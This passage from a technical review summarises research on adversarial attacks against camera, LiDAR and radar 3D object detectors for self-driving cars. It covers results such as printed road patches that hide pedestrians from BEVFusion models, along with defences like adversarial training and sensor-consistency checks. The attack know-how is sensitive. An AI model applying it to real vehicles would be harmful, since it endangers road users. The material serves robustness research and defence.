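BEVDet and BEVDepth differ only in depth estimation, and BEVDepth's better depth estimates helped more under attack than on clean images. Under pixel and patch attacks, BEVDepth's average NDS was 39.6% higher than BEVDet's with the smaller ResNet-50 backbone and 21% higher with ResNet-101. On clean images, it was about 8% higher with either backbone.

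Xie and colleagues also suggest that detectors without a depth estimate can be even more robust, and DETR3D had the best NDS of the six under both attacks. This result supports the claim less than it seems to, because DETR3D led BEVDepth by 4.8 points of NDS but only 0.4 points of mAP under the classification attack. It placed and described the objects it still detected better, but hardly found more of them. DETR3D also received larger images, at 1600 × 900 pixels compared with about 704 × 256 for BEVDepth.

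Some versions combine the current images with earlier ones. Adding an unaltered earlier frame raised the average attacked NDS of BEVDepth with ResNet-50 from 14.9% to 21.4%. But when the attack altered every frame, BEVFormer-Base scored 14.5% with its memory of earlier frames and 15.9% without it, because errors carried over from one frame to the next. An attacker with lasting access to the camera feed could alter every frame.

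### The same noise with and without LiDAR

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, tested fewer detectors but included two with LiDAR. They raised each detector's whole training loss with the fast gradient sign method and with 10 steps of projected gradient descent, for values of ε from 0.1 to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. These are the mAP figures for the 10-step attack on the images:

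| Detector | Image features in a bird's-eye-view map? | Clean (%) | ε = 0.1 (%) | ε = 1 (%) | ε = 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | No | 29.8 | 25.4 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| BEVDet | Yes | 29.2 | 17.2 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| BEVDepth | Yes | 33.2 | 21.0 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| DETR3D | No | 34.7 | 19.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| BEVFormer | Yes | 37.0 | 15.7 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| TransFusion (camera and LiDAR) | No | 67.2 | 64.4 | 48.7 | 28.3 |
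| BEVFusion (camera and LiDAR) | Yes | 68.5 | 62.8 | 30.7 | 7.5 |

An ε of 0.1 cut BEVFormer's mAP by more than half. Ordinary image files store whole numbers, so they can't hold a change this small, and the attacker would have to alter the values after the software has converted them for the network. An ε of 1 fits in a file, and it left every camera-only detector below 10% mAP.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that detectors with a bird's-eye-view map are more vulnerable to adversarial noise. The comparison of FCOS3D with BEVDet supports this. Retraining BEVDet on larger images raised its NDS at ε = 1 from 6.8% to 10.8%, but FCOS3D still had 19.1%. The other camera-only pair is less convincing, since DETR3D and BEVFormer were almost level at ε = 1. (The paper's text gives BEVFormer's mAP there as 6.3% under projected gradient descent, but its own table shows 1.6%, and 6.3% for the single-step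 attack.)

This conclusion seems to conflict with the finding that such detectors resist attacks on position. The conflict arises partly because the earlier comparison counted DETR3D as a bird's-eye-view model and Zhu and colleagues don't. The choice of loss also matters. Both studies count BEVDet, BEVDepth and BEVFormer as bird's-eye-view models. In the results of Xie and colleagues above, all three had a higher mAP than FCOS3D under the localisation attack but a lower one under the classification attack. The classification result matches their lower mAP under the 10-step attack at ε = 1.

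To find out where the damage arises, Zhu and colleagues measured how much the attack changed the image features of DETR3D and BEVFormer, which share a backbone design. The changes were nearly equal, with normalised errors of 4.75 and 4.80, so they attribute BEVFormer's greater weakness to its bird's-eye-view map. In one plotted example, the attack created strong activity in empty parts of the map, and the detector reported many objects that weren't there. They don't count missed and falsely detected objects separately.

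LiDAR helped a great deal at every ε. At ε = 8, TransFusion kept 42% of its clean mAP and BEVFusion kept 11%, while no camera-only detector kept more than about 4%. This agrees with the results on fused YOLO detectors. But BEVFusion still lost 61 points of mAP when only the images were attacked. Random image noise affected it much less, and noise strong enough to cut BEVFormer from 37.0% to 16.5% lowered BEVFusion only to 63.4%. AVOD showed the same contrast between a sensor's influence in normal use and the damage an attacker can do through it.

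BEVFusion merges the image map with the LiDAR map before proposing objects, whereas TransFusion proposes objects from LiDAR alone and uses the images afterwards. A perturbed image can therefore keep BEVFusion from proposing a car, but in TransFusion it can only affect what happens to the proposal later. TransFusion's mAP differed by no more than 0.1 points between ε = 4 and ε = 8. The plateau may be the limit of the damage that perturbing the images can do, or only the limit of a 10-step attack.

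BEVFusion became the more robust of the two when Zhu and colleagues perturbed only the LiDAR points. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) also reports large drops for TransFusion when the LiDAR malfunctions, and gives the same reason, that TransFusion depends on LiDAR for proposals.

Research has since shifted largely from pixel noise to things an attacker could put on a road. *SABER* (2025) inserts adversarial 3D objects into the scene, and *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) designs patterns for vehicle surfaces. Researchers still use white-box pixel attacks to test defences. *RESBev* (2026), for example, applies them to all the camera images with perturbation bounds from 1/255 to 16/255.

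### Blur on the front camera of camera-radar detectors

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* instead applies blur or lens distortion that is not fitted to the detector, so the attacker computes no gradients. The strongest Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average over a square 75 pixels wide, which is easy to see. The results are therefore weak evidence about small perturbations, but they show how much these detectors depend on the camera.

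Two of the five models detect objects. CRN uses radar to help lift image features into a bird's-eye view, then combines the two sensors' features with attention. RADIANT extracts features from each sensor and associates the radar returns with objects in the image. Their mAP at the strongest setting of each camera attack was:

| Attack on the front camera | CRN (%) | RADIANT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 36.3 |
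| Gaussian blur | 35.3 | 27.2 |
| Median blur | 35.3 | 27.1 |
| Bilateral blur | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Vertical motion blur | 35.4 | 27.2 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 35.3 | 27.1 |
| Radial blur | 35.4 | 27.1 |
| Rotational blur | 35.8 | 27.1 |
| Lens distortion | 36.6 | 27.0 |

The distortions are very different but end at nearly the same score, and widening the median blur from 45 to 75 pixels didn't lower CRN's mAP at all. This is probably because the attacks altered only the front camera out of six, though the paper doesn't say so. Once the front image is useless, more blur can't do further harm, and the detector still finds the objects at the sides and behind. Both detectors' mAP falls to 75% of its clean value at worst despite their different designs, which is consistent with this. If the explanation is right, radar helped detect few of the objects in front of the car, and the overall drop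 of 25% greatly understates the damage there. Scoring the front view separately would test this directly.

Corrupting the radar lowered the scores much less. Depth errors of 200% caused the largest drops, from 57.5% to 53.0% for CRN and from 38.0% to 36.5% for RADIANT. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered CRN by 1.6 percentage points and RADIANT by 1.0. Adding 10% false points raised both scores slightly. The clean scores are higher in the radar tests than in the camera tests, for no stated reason, so only the relative drops are comparable. These were at most 8% for radar, against 25% for one camera out of six.

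The paper explains this by the order in which such detectors work. They commonly find candidate objects in the image first, then keep only the radar points that fit a candidate and give doubtful points little weight. False radar points on an empty road therefore have no candidate to fit, and the detector may never use the radar points from a car that the camera misses.

These detectors therefore reverse the order in TransFusion, where LiDAR proposes the objects and the camera comes second. In both cases, the detector is most vulnerable to attacks on the sensor that makes the proposals. This pattern helps predict where a detector will be weak, but the evidence for it doesn't come from a controlled test, since TransFusion and BEVFusion differ in more than the order of their sensors. The pattern also can't predict which sensor matters more when both contribute to the proposals. *AdvMTO* (2026)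 inserted adversarial objects and replaced one sensor's data at a time. On BEVFusion, changing the LiDAR data lowered the target's score more than changing the image did, even though pixel noise damages the same detector's performance. On DeepInteraction, another camera-LiDAR model, changing the image had the larger effect. The comparison was uneven, however, because the image test changed only the front camera's data, while the LiDAR test changed the current scan and all the earlier ones that the detector used.

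## Which image regions matter in six camera-LiDAR detectors

Zhu and colleagues altered whole camera images, so their results don't show which regions matter. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) mapped the vulnerable regions for six camera-LiDAR detectors and one camera-only detector. Most of the detectors are vulnerable mainly to changes on the objects themselves. In two of them, a pattern on an empty stretch of road can hide nearby pedestrians.

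### A mask that shows where changes matter

A region's sensitivity is roughly the largest drop in detection scores that an attacker can cause by repainting only that region. Measuring it directly would require fitting a separate patch to every region. A 704 × 256 pixel image contains 45,056 blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, and fitting a single patch can take thousands of steps.

Cheng and colleagues fit all the regions at once instead. They optimise a replacement image p for every camera, together with a mask M that controls how strongly p shows through at each position:

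x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

Where M is 0, the original pixel stays the same, and where M is 1, p replaces it completely. The perturbation is therefore δ = M · (p − x). If a mid-grey pixel has the value 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, p is 1 and M is 0.1, the pixel changes by 0.05, or about 13 on the 0-to-255 scale. No bound ε limits the change, so a pixel can go from black to white.

The optimiser leaves the LiDAR scan alone and minimises:

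average of (detection scores)² + λ · average of M²

The first term pulls the scores of the detected objects towards zero. The second pulls the mask towards zero, so M stays high only where it lowers the scores enough to offset the penalty. Here λ weights the penalty on the mask's opacity, whereas in the attack on AVOD it weights the penalty on the size of the pixel changes. Cheng and colleagues set λ to 1.

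To keep M between 0 and 1, they compute it from an unrestricted number m:

M = ½ · tanh(γ · m) + ½

Each m covers a block of 2 × 2 pixels, and γ, also set to 1, controls how quickly M moves towards its extremes.

A simplified case with two regions shows why the finished mask reveals sensitivity. Suppose a car scores 0.8, a fully opaque mask on the car would lower the score by 0.8, and one on the road would lower it by 0.1. If these effects are linear and λ is 1, the optimiser minimises:

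(0.8 − 0.8 · M_car − 0.1 · M_road)² + M_car² + M_road²

The minimum is at M_car = 0.39 and M_road = 0.05. The car's mask value is eight times the road's, and so is its effect on the score. Real detectors aren't linear, so their mask values won't be as closely proportional to the effects.

Such a map differs from the heatmaps of Grad-CAM and similar methods, which highlight the parts of an image that support the network's current output. Those heatmaps would mostly highlight the cars and pedestrians and could miss a patch of road that affects the output only when someone alters it.

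Each map took 2,000 iterations and about 1.2 hours on one graphics card. Cheng and colleagues averaged over ten scenes and called a detector object-sensitive if:

average M inside the object boxes > 3 × average M outside them

The boxes are those the detector outputs on the clean images. A detector that fails this test counts as globally sensitive. For example, a detector with averages of 0.6 inside the boxes and 0.1 outside is object-sensitive, but one with averages of 0.6 and 0.3 is globally sensitive. The factor of 3 is a chosen cutoff, so detectors with inside-to-outside ratios of 2.9 and 3.1 get different labels despite being nearly alike.

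### Only the two BEVFusion models are globally sensitive

The six detectors combine camera and LiDAR data in quite different ways. Two separate designs share the name BEVFusion, and the suffixes MIT and PKU distinguish them.

| Detector | How it combines the sensors | Image backbone | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointAugmenting | Attaches image features to the LiDAR points before detection | Convolutional network | Object |
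| UVTR | Places image and LiDAR features in a shared 3D grid | ResNet | Object |
| TransFusion | Proposes objects from LiDAR, then uses attention to add image features | ResNet | Object |
| DeepInteraction | Uses attention to exchange information between image and LiDAR features | ResNet | Object |
| BEVFusion-MIT | Joins an image map and a LiDAR map in bird's-eye view | Swin transformer | Global |
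| BEVFusion-PKU | Joins an image map and a LiDAR map in bird's-eye view | Swin transformer | Global |
| BEVFormer | Uses cameras only | ResNet | Object |

To check the maps, Cheng and colleagues placed a 50 × 50 pixel patch either on the road or on two pedestrians and optimized it to lower every detection score in the scene. On DeepInteraction, the road patch had almost no effect, and the pedestrian patch hid little besides the pedestrians. On BEVFusion-PKU, both patches also hid surrounding objects. This tests the maps' predictions directly, but in only one scene. The two detectors' maps kept their general pattern when the mask used coarser blocks, up to 16 pixels wide.

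How much a detector gains from its cameras doesn't predict its sensitivity type. Cheng and colleagues compare the published mAP of five of the fused detectors with that of LiDAR-only versions. Adding cameras raised mAP by 0.7 percentage points for DeepInteraction, 3.0 for BEVFusion-PKU, 3.4 for TransFusion, 4.5 for UVTR and 8.8 for BEVFusion-MIT. BEVFusion-PKU gains less than TransFusion or UVTR, but it is the only one of the three that a change to the road can disrupt.

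Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the image backbone. Each layer of ResNet, a convolutional network, usually combines a pixel's features only with those of its immediate neighbours, in a 3 × 3 window. The Swin transformer uses attention, which can combine features over longer distances, so a strange pattern on the road can alter the features of a pedestrian some way off.

The table alone isn't enough to show that the backbone affects which regions are sensitive, because the two detectors with a Swin backbone are also the only two that join bird's-eye-view maps. Cheng and colleagues therefore retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet-50 backbone and kept its fusion method. The sensitive regions became more concentrated on the objects, which is good evidence that the backbone has an effect. But they retrained only one model, and the comparison relies on how its sensitivity map looks.

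The way a detector combines camera and LiDAR features may also matter. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) tried several ways of joining BEVFusion's two maps and found that plain averaging handled corrupted or missing sensor data better overall than concatenation, which stacks the features side by side. Kim and Ghosh had suspected that averaging added to the risk in AVOD. The corruptions in *SB-BEVFusion* weren't tailored to the detector, so the result may not hold under attack.

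### Patches on the road and on a car

Cheng and colleagues then used the maps to choose where to put visible patches. For the road attack, they used a nuScenes scene in which the recording car waits at a traffic light. They fitted a 2 × 2.5 metre patch, lying 7 metres ahead, to the first 245 frames and tested it on the other 245. For the object attack, they used a scene with a car driving ahead and put a 1 × 1 metre patch on its rear, covering about a ninth of it. They again fitted the patch to the first half of the frames and tested it on the second. In both attacks, software calculated where the patch would appear in the front image, and the LiDAR scan stayed the same.

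| Detector | mAP, clean | mAP, patch on road | Car's mean score, clean | Car's mean score, patch on car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
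| BEVFormer | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The road patch worked only on the two globally sensitive detectors, as expected from the sensitivity maps. Pedestrian AP fell from 0.989 to 0.337 on BEVFusion-MIT, the largest drop of any class, and from 0.990 to 0.242 on BEVFusion-PKU, nearly the largest. The attack is optimized only to lower scores, so missed objects probably account for most of the drop in AP.

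The attack also weakened as the patch moved farther away. A larger patch, measuring 3 × 5 metres, cut BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by 59% at 9 metres, by 9% at 9.5 metres and by almost nothing at 10 metres. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a more distant patch covers too few pixels. But moving it from 9 to 9.5 metres shrinks it in the image by only about 15%, so a failed optimisation may also have contributed.

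The patch on the car worked on every detector. Across the six fused models, the car's mean score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, below the detection threshold of 0.3, though we can't tell from the mean in how many frames the car vanished. TransFusion had the largest relative drop of the six, at 89%, almost the same as the 90% for the camera-only BEVFormer. This is surprising, since TransFusion withstood small image perturbations better than any other detector that Zhu and colleagues tested. TransFusion still proposes the car from LiDAR data, but a strong enough pattern on the car can apparently make the later image step reject the proposal.

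An attacker can also hide one car from a globally sensitive detector without hiding the others. When the loss included only the target's score, the mAP for other objects hardly changed, even on the BEVFusion models. The small test patch had impaired detection across the scene on BEVFusion-PKU because its loss covered every object.

These results come from one scene per attack. The car at the traffic light doesn't move, so the training and test frames share a background and probably many of the same objects. The table is more convincing as a comparison between detectors than as an estimate of how often such a patch would work elsewhere.

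### Thirty replaced front images

Cheng and colleagues also tested a printed road patch against BEVFusion-PKU without equipping a car with sensors. They took 30 nuScenes frames that showed pedestrians crossing ahead, asked three people to stand in similar positions on a closed road, and photographed them with a phone on a tripod. They replaced the front images with these photographs and kept the other five camera views and the LiDAR scans from the original recordings.

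Without the patch, the average pedestrian score was 0.672, compared with 0.673 for the original images, so pairing the new photographs with the old scans barely affected detection. With the patch on the ground, the average fell to 0.217, and the three people's scores fell by 65% to 72%. In the morning, under different light, the patch lowered the average from 0.663 to 0.253.

The test shows that the pattern still works after printing, lighting and a real lens have altered its colours, which an attack on stored images can't show. It is less informative about fusion in a real car, because the LiDAR never scanned these people or the patch. The scans came from other pedestrians whose positions only roughly match. Any mismatch would be present with and without the patch, so it can't alone explain the drop, but it might weaken the detector's evidence for a pedestrian and make the patch more effective.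 The camera was also stationary, and no driving software used the result.

### From visible patches to small changes

A small perturbation would also affect the final score through the image features, but it can change each pixel far less than these patches can.

The maps can also mislead about perturbations spread over the whole image. The rule for object sensitivity compares averages per pixel, but such a perturbation adds up the effects of all the pixels. Suppose objects cover 5% of an image and each object pixel affects the score five times as much as a background pixel. In the linear model used earlier for worst-case sensitivity, the objects contribute 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 and the background 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The background then accounts for 79% of the possible drop, even though the detector would count as object-sensitive. For DeepInteraction, the real ratio may be far higher than five, because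 even an unrestricted patch on the road had almost no effect.

The maps are probably most useful for deciding which pixels an attacker can leave unchanged. Confining a small perturbation to one car, as Park, Chen and Mao apparently did with their mask, should weaken the attack only slightly on an object-sensitive detector. On the BEVFusion models, it would exclude background pixels that could help hide the car. Nobody appears to have tested this with a small perturbation bound.

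*AdvMTO* comes closest, having tested limited colour changes on three of the same detectors. It digitally inserted a traffic cone 6.5 metres ahead of the car in nuScenes scenes and added simulated LiDAR returns for it. It altered only the cone's surface colours, fitting one set per detector to work across many scenes. The test covered 181 placements in which all three detectors had found the unaltered cone. The table compares the fall in the cone's mean score with the fall Cheng and colleagues measured for the patched car. The colour-change limit of 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale equals about 20 on the 0-to-255 scale.

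| Detector | Unrestricted patch on a car: fall in score (%) | Cone colours changed by at most 0.08: fall in score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 90.0 | 87.0 |
| DeepInteraction | 83.3 | 75.6 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 69.4 | 15.1 |

The order is the same in both columns. DeepInteraction uses LiDAR but was nearly as easy to fool as the camera-only BEVFormer. Random colours that changed the cone's appearance by a similar amount didn't lower its mean score on any of the three detectors, so the attack depended on fitting the colours to the detector.

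BEVFusion-MIT resisted the attack much better, and allowing larger changes hardly helped the attacker. With a limit of 0.40, the cone's score fell by 17%, and only about 23% of the detected cones dropped below the threshold of 0.3. On DeepInteraction, every cone dropped below that threshold at the same limit. BEVFusion-MIT may have resisted partly because a cone covers few pixels and its colours had to work in many scenes, whereas the patch was fitted to one car in one scene. The model's global sensitivity may also have helped, since recolouring a cone leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

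## Defences tried against camera-only attacks on fused detectors

Defences are easy to overrate because an attacker fits a perturbation to one particular detector, and almost any change to that detector can stop it from working. In the four-pixel image used earlier to explain gradients, the gradient was (0.03, −0.01, 0.02, −0.04), and the perturbation (−2, +2, −2, +2) lowered the car's score from 0.68 to 0.48. If a defender retrains the detector and the gradient becomes (0.03, 0.02, −0.02, −0.03), the old perturbation lowers the score by only 0.04, and the detector still reports the car. But if the attacker recomputes the perturbation as (−2, −2, +2, +2), the score falls to 0.48 again. The retrained detector is as vulnerable as the original, though a test with the old image would have made it look secure.

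An adaptive attack is one that takes the defence into account. A white-box attacker can always run one, so a defence's results mean little until someone has tested it against an adaptive attack.

### Fewer colour levels

Park, Chen and Mao (2020) tried a defence called feature squeezing, which removes fine detail from the image before it reaches the detector. They reduced each colour value to 2 bits, or four possible levels. This lowered AVOD's AP on clean data from 73 to 67.65, and two newly trained versions of the detector gave similar results. Park, Chen and Mao attribute the modest drop to AVOD's reliance on LiDAR.

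On 81 of the earlier adversarial examples, the defence recovered 46 vehicles (57%), counting a vehicle as recovered if AVOD detected it with a score above 10% and an IoU above 0.5. The test included no new perturbations computed against the squeezed input. An adaptive attacker could still use the old ones, so 46 is the most vehicles the defence could save out of these 81.

Even such drastic rounding can leave the average size of a perturbation unchanged, which may be why 35 vehicles stayed hidden. Suppose the software rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 0, 85, 170 and 255. A change from 120 to 118 disappears because both values become 85, but a change from 128 to 126 becomes a drop from 170 to 85. If the pixel values are spread evenly over the scale and the attack moves each by 2, about one in 42 crosses a boundary and changes by 85. The perturbation becomes coarser, but in this simplified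 case the average change is still 2. An attacker who knows about the rounding can also concentrate on values near a boundary, where a change of 2 becomes a change of 85.

### Training AVOD to cope with one bad sensor

In 2021, Park and colleagues retrained AVOD in four ways and tested their disappearance and spoofing attacks on the same vehicles as in their main experiment. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

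| Version of AVOD | Disappearance | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Trained on common distortions | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| MaxSSN loss | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| MaxSSN loss and latent ensemble layer | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Adversarial training | 0.63 | 0.51 |

For the version trained on common distortions, a standard set of image distortions was applied to every training image. This training tested the belief that exposure to conditions such as fog and snow also protects a detector against attacks, and it provided hardly any protection.

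The next two versions use methods that Kim and Ghosh designed for noisy sensors. MaxSSN stands for "maximum single source noise". It adds noise n_i to one sensor at a time, computes the detector's loss L each time, and keeps the largest:

L_MaxSSN = max over sensors i of L( y, f(x with n_i added to sensor i only) )

Training alternates between clean and noisy batches. For each noisy batch, the detector runs once with a noisy image and once with a noisy LiDAR scan, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the higher of the two losses.

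This differs from adding noise to both sensors at once, as the earlier linear model of fusion shows. Suppose the camera's own information has a weight of 1, the LiDAR's own information a weight of 5, and the information they share a weight of 10. If training adds noise to both sensors together, the best solution splits the shared weight evenly. Camera noise then causes an expected squared error of 1² + 5² = 26 times the noise variance, while LiDAR noise causes 5² + 5² = 50 times. MaxSSN shifts the split to 6.2 for the camera and 3.8 for the LiDAR, which makes both errors 39.4 times the noise variance. This raises the error from camera noise but lowers the worst-case error.

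The latent ensemble layer replaces AVOD's averaging of same-numbered channels. It stacks the channels from both sensors and computes each output channel as a learned weighted sum of them all, followed by a simple nonlinear function. A penalty pushes many of the weights towards zero, so an output channel can use two LiDAR channels and one image channel, for example, or LiDAR alone.

Kim and Ghosh tested both methods on AVOD with heavy random noise. For cars of moderate difficulty, the results were:

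| Fusion and training | Clean AP (%) | Lowest AP with noise on one sensor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, normal training | 72.74 | 41.84 |
| Averaging, MaxSSN | 67.10 | 62.14 |
| Latent ensemble layer, normal training | 67.69 | 53.95 |
| Latent ensemble layer, MaxSSN | 65.00 | 60.39 |

They describe the methods as preserving performance on clean data. With averaging and MaxSSN, AP for easy cars barely changed (76.41% to 76.28%), but AP for moderate cars fell by 5.6 percentage points. Park and colleagues also report a drop in clean AP for both MaxSSN versions, without giving figures.

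The protection against noise mostly didn't carry over to attacks. MaxSSN recovered about two thirds of the AP that AVOD had lost to noise, but it lowered the disappearance rate only from 0.94 to 0.87. This is consistent with a detector learning to tolerate random noise while remaining sensitive to changes designed to fool it. Adding the layer to MaxSSN slightly lowered the worst AP under noise, but it helped against both attacks, and helped a great deal against spoofing.

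The attacks in these tests may not have been adaptive. Park and colleagues don't say whether they computed new perturbations for each retrained detector, though they probably did. Perturbations usually lose much of their effect on a different network, so old ones are unlikely to have hidden 92% of vehicles from a detector with new weights.

The disappearance attack has no fixed limit on distortion, so its success rate could stay high even if a defence forced the attacker to make much larger changes to the image. Park and colleagues report the median distortion only for the undefended detector. They also don't say how they treated vehicles that a retrained detector missed even in the clean image. Counting those as successful attacks would make a defence look worse than it is.

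### Adversarial training

Adversarial training gave the largest reduction, to 0.63. Park and colleagues used a preliminary version of Zhang and Wang's technique for object detectors. The training again lowered clean AP by an amount they don't state. Nearly two thirds of the vehicles still disappeared, but Park and colleagues take the result as a sign that a better training algorithm could work.

Wang and colleagues studied adversarial training in much more detail, on their fused YOLOv4 detectors and on AVOD. It solves two problems, one inside the other:

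minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(x + M · δ, y; θ) ]

The inner problem is the attack, which is to find the most damaging perturbation δ within the bound. The outer problem is to adjust the detector's weights θ to reduce that damage. Because the weights keep changing, the perturbations have to be recomputed throughout training, and Wang and colleagues saved time by using a single sign step from a random starting point. They allowed image changes of up to 2 and, for the YOLO models, shifts of up to 0.3 metres in the LiDAR points. They then ran white-box projected gradient descent attacks on the trained detectors, so these results come from adaptive attacks.

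On the Waymo data, training on full-image attacks lowered the early-fusion detector's clean mAP from 0.361 to 0.200. It also made that detector less robust to image attacks, except very strong full-image attacks, under which every model did badly. The late-fusion detector became more robust, but only to full-image attacks.

Adversarial training on images clearly improved the early-fusion detector's robustness to perturbations that Wang and colleagues computed on an image-only detector and then transferred. But the same kind of training often made white-box attacks more damaging, so testing only transferred attacks would have made the defence look better than it was.

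Detectors trained on full-image attacks also became much more vulnerable to changes in the LiDAR data, and those trained on LiDAR attacks usually became somewhat more vulnerable to image attacks. Based on the linear model, this may be partly because a detector that learns to rely less on its camera has to take more of the shared information from LiDAR, so errors in the LiDAR data matter more. But that doesn't explain why training on image attacks also made early fusion more vulnerable to image attacks.

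Wang and colleagues suggest overfitting as an explanation. They consider an attack that can change every pixel unrealistically strong, and say that a detector trained against it becomes too cautious. In one of their examples, a late-fusion detector trained this way draws a huge box around a car, even in a clean image. The box is too large to count as correct. For example, a box 1.5 times the car's width and height would have an IoU of at most 1/2.25 = 0.44, below the commonly required 0.5.

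If this explanation is right, limiting the training attacks should help, and it did. When the perturbations stayed inside the boxes around cars, training cost less on clean data and did less harm to the other sensor, although it still added little protection against image attacks. The clean mAP scores on KITTI show the same pattern (AVOD's scores cover cars only):

| Attacks used in training | Early fusion | Late fusion | AVOD |
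|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.744 |
| Full image | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.685 |
| Image, car boxes only | 0.441 | 0.422 | 0.709 |
| Full LiDAR scan | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.653 |
| LiDAR, cars only | 0.412 | 0.417 | 0.699 |
| Both sensors, full | 0.424 | 0.405 | 0.672 |
| Both sensors, cars only | 0.446 | 0.428 | 0.713 |

The defences reduced clean accuracy much less on KITTI than on Waymo. Full-image training lowered early fusion's clean mAP by 14% on KITTI, compared with 45% on Waymo. One difference is that the KITTI models started from weights already trained on Waymo, while the Waymo models started from scratch.

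Attacking both sensors during training worked better than attacking one. The early-fusion detector became slightly more robust than its undefended version to attacks on the full image and on the full LiDAR scan. The late-fusion detector still did worse than its undefended version under image attacks. Restricting the joint training attacks to cars gave better results in almost every test, even against attacks on the whole input.

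Kim and Ghosh analysed joint training for a simple linear classifier. They concluded that training against attacks on both sensors at once can protect as well as training against the worse of two single-sensor attacks, as long as neither sensor's own information dominates. Joint training does not guarantee this protection, however, because it does not favour an even split of the shared weight between the sensors. With weights of 1 for each sensor's own information and 10 for the shared information, a joint attack does damage of 12ε however the classifier divides the shared weight. The worse single-sensor attack does 6ε under an even split and 11ε if one sensor carries all of the shared weight.

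Wang and colleagues found that training AVOD on image attacks made it slightly more robust to them but less robust to LiDAR attacks. The benefit seems smaller than the fall from 0.94 to 0.63 in Park and colleagues' test, but the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues trained and tested with attacks that misplace boxes, so their results don't show how well adversarial training prevents disappearance.

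### Finding the sensor that disagrees

Park and colleagues suggested that a car's sensors could validate one another before the final detection. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* also recommends consistency checks between sensors but doesn't test any. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues built a detector with such a check and attacked it.

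Their detector finds objects in 2D from three inputs: a colour image, a depth map from LiDAR and a depth map estimated from a pair of stereo cameras. A small "odd-one-out" network compares the features from all three and outputs four probabilities, one for each input having been altered and one for all of them being clean. The detector also has four ways of fusing the features. Three of them each leave out one input, and the fourth uses everything. The final features are a weighted sum:

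z = sum over i of o_i · e_i

Here e_i is the result of fusion i, and o_i is the corresponding probability. If the network gives a probability of 0.9 that the image has been altered, the fusion that ignores the image gets 90% of the weight.

Yang and colleagues trained the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers on attacked inputs but left the feature extractors alone, so they had to train only about 3.3% of the model's parameters. They then ran 10 steps of projected gradient descent through the whole defended detector, with ε at about 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. This was an adaptive attack, and the defence held up well. The table gives AP for cars of moderate difficulty:

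| Fusion method | Clean (%) | Colour image attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, normal training | 93.5 | 14.3 |
| Averaging, normal training | 93.6 | 12.6 |
| Latent ensemble layer, robust training | 71.4 | 3.95 |
| Gating, robust training | 89.4 | 57.2 |
| Odd-one-out | 90.6 | 85.1 |

Gating multiplies each sensor's features by weights that the network computes from the input. The latent ensemble layer did worse than no defence, though it helped moderately on AVOD. Yang and colleagues had to adapt the layer to their model, and its low clean AP suggests that the adaptation didn't work well.

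The odd-one-out network recognised 93.5% of attacked images and passed 96.2% of clean inputs. Its success depends on highly redundant inputs. A detector trained without the colour image scored 90.4% for cars, almost the same as the defended detector on clean inputs and higher than the defended detector under attack. Someone worried only about attacks on the colour image could therefore do as well by training a detector without it. The defence is more useful when the defender doesn't know which input the attacker will choose. It also kept AP above 87% when the attack altered either depth map.

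The defence also needs at least three inputs. If a camera and a LiDAR give conflicting results about a car, the conflict alone doesn't show which is wrong, but a third input can help decide. In this test, the third input was a stereo depth map, which also came from cameras. The attack changed the colour image and left the depth map intact. But if the same camera supplies both, an attacker who alters its image before the depth calculation would corrupt two of the three inputs, and the majority could then be wrong.

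A longer attack, or one aimed specifically at disappearance, might also be more effective than this 10-step one. An adaptive test can show only that a defence withstood a particular attack. Provably robust training guarantees a limit on the damage any perturbation of a given size can do, but Yang and colleagues note that this research had focused mainly on models that take a single image as input. None of the defences described here provides such a guarantee.

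### Predicting the scene from the previous frame

*RESBev* (2026) compares the current camera data with a prediction based on the recent past, so it doesn't need a third sensor. It is an add-on for models that build a bird's-eye-view map. One network takes the map from the previous frame, together with the car's own movement, and predicts what the current map should contain. A second network uses attention to pick out the parts of the actual current map that fit the prediction, and adds them to it:

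final map = predicted map + α · (matching information from the current map)

The gate α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the current information gets through. A prediction can't include a car that has just come into view, so the system has to accept some current information even when the image may be corrupted.

Much of the evaluation concerns segmentation, which labels each cell of the map as vehicle or not, but it includes detection with BEVFormer and BEVFusion. The attacks change only the camera images. The bounds below are on the 0-to-255 scale, and each score is the average NDS over three attack strengths:

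| Attack | BEVFormer (%) | With RESBev (%) | BEVFusion (%) | With RESBev (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 71.7 |
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 1 to 4 | 30.10 | 50.21 | 52.18 | 70.81 |
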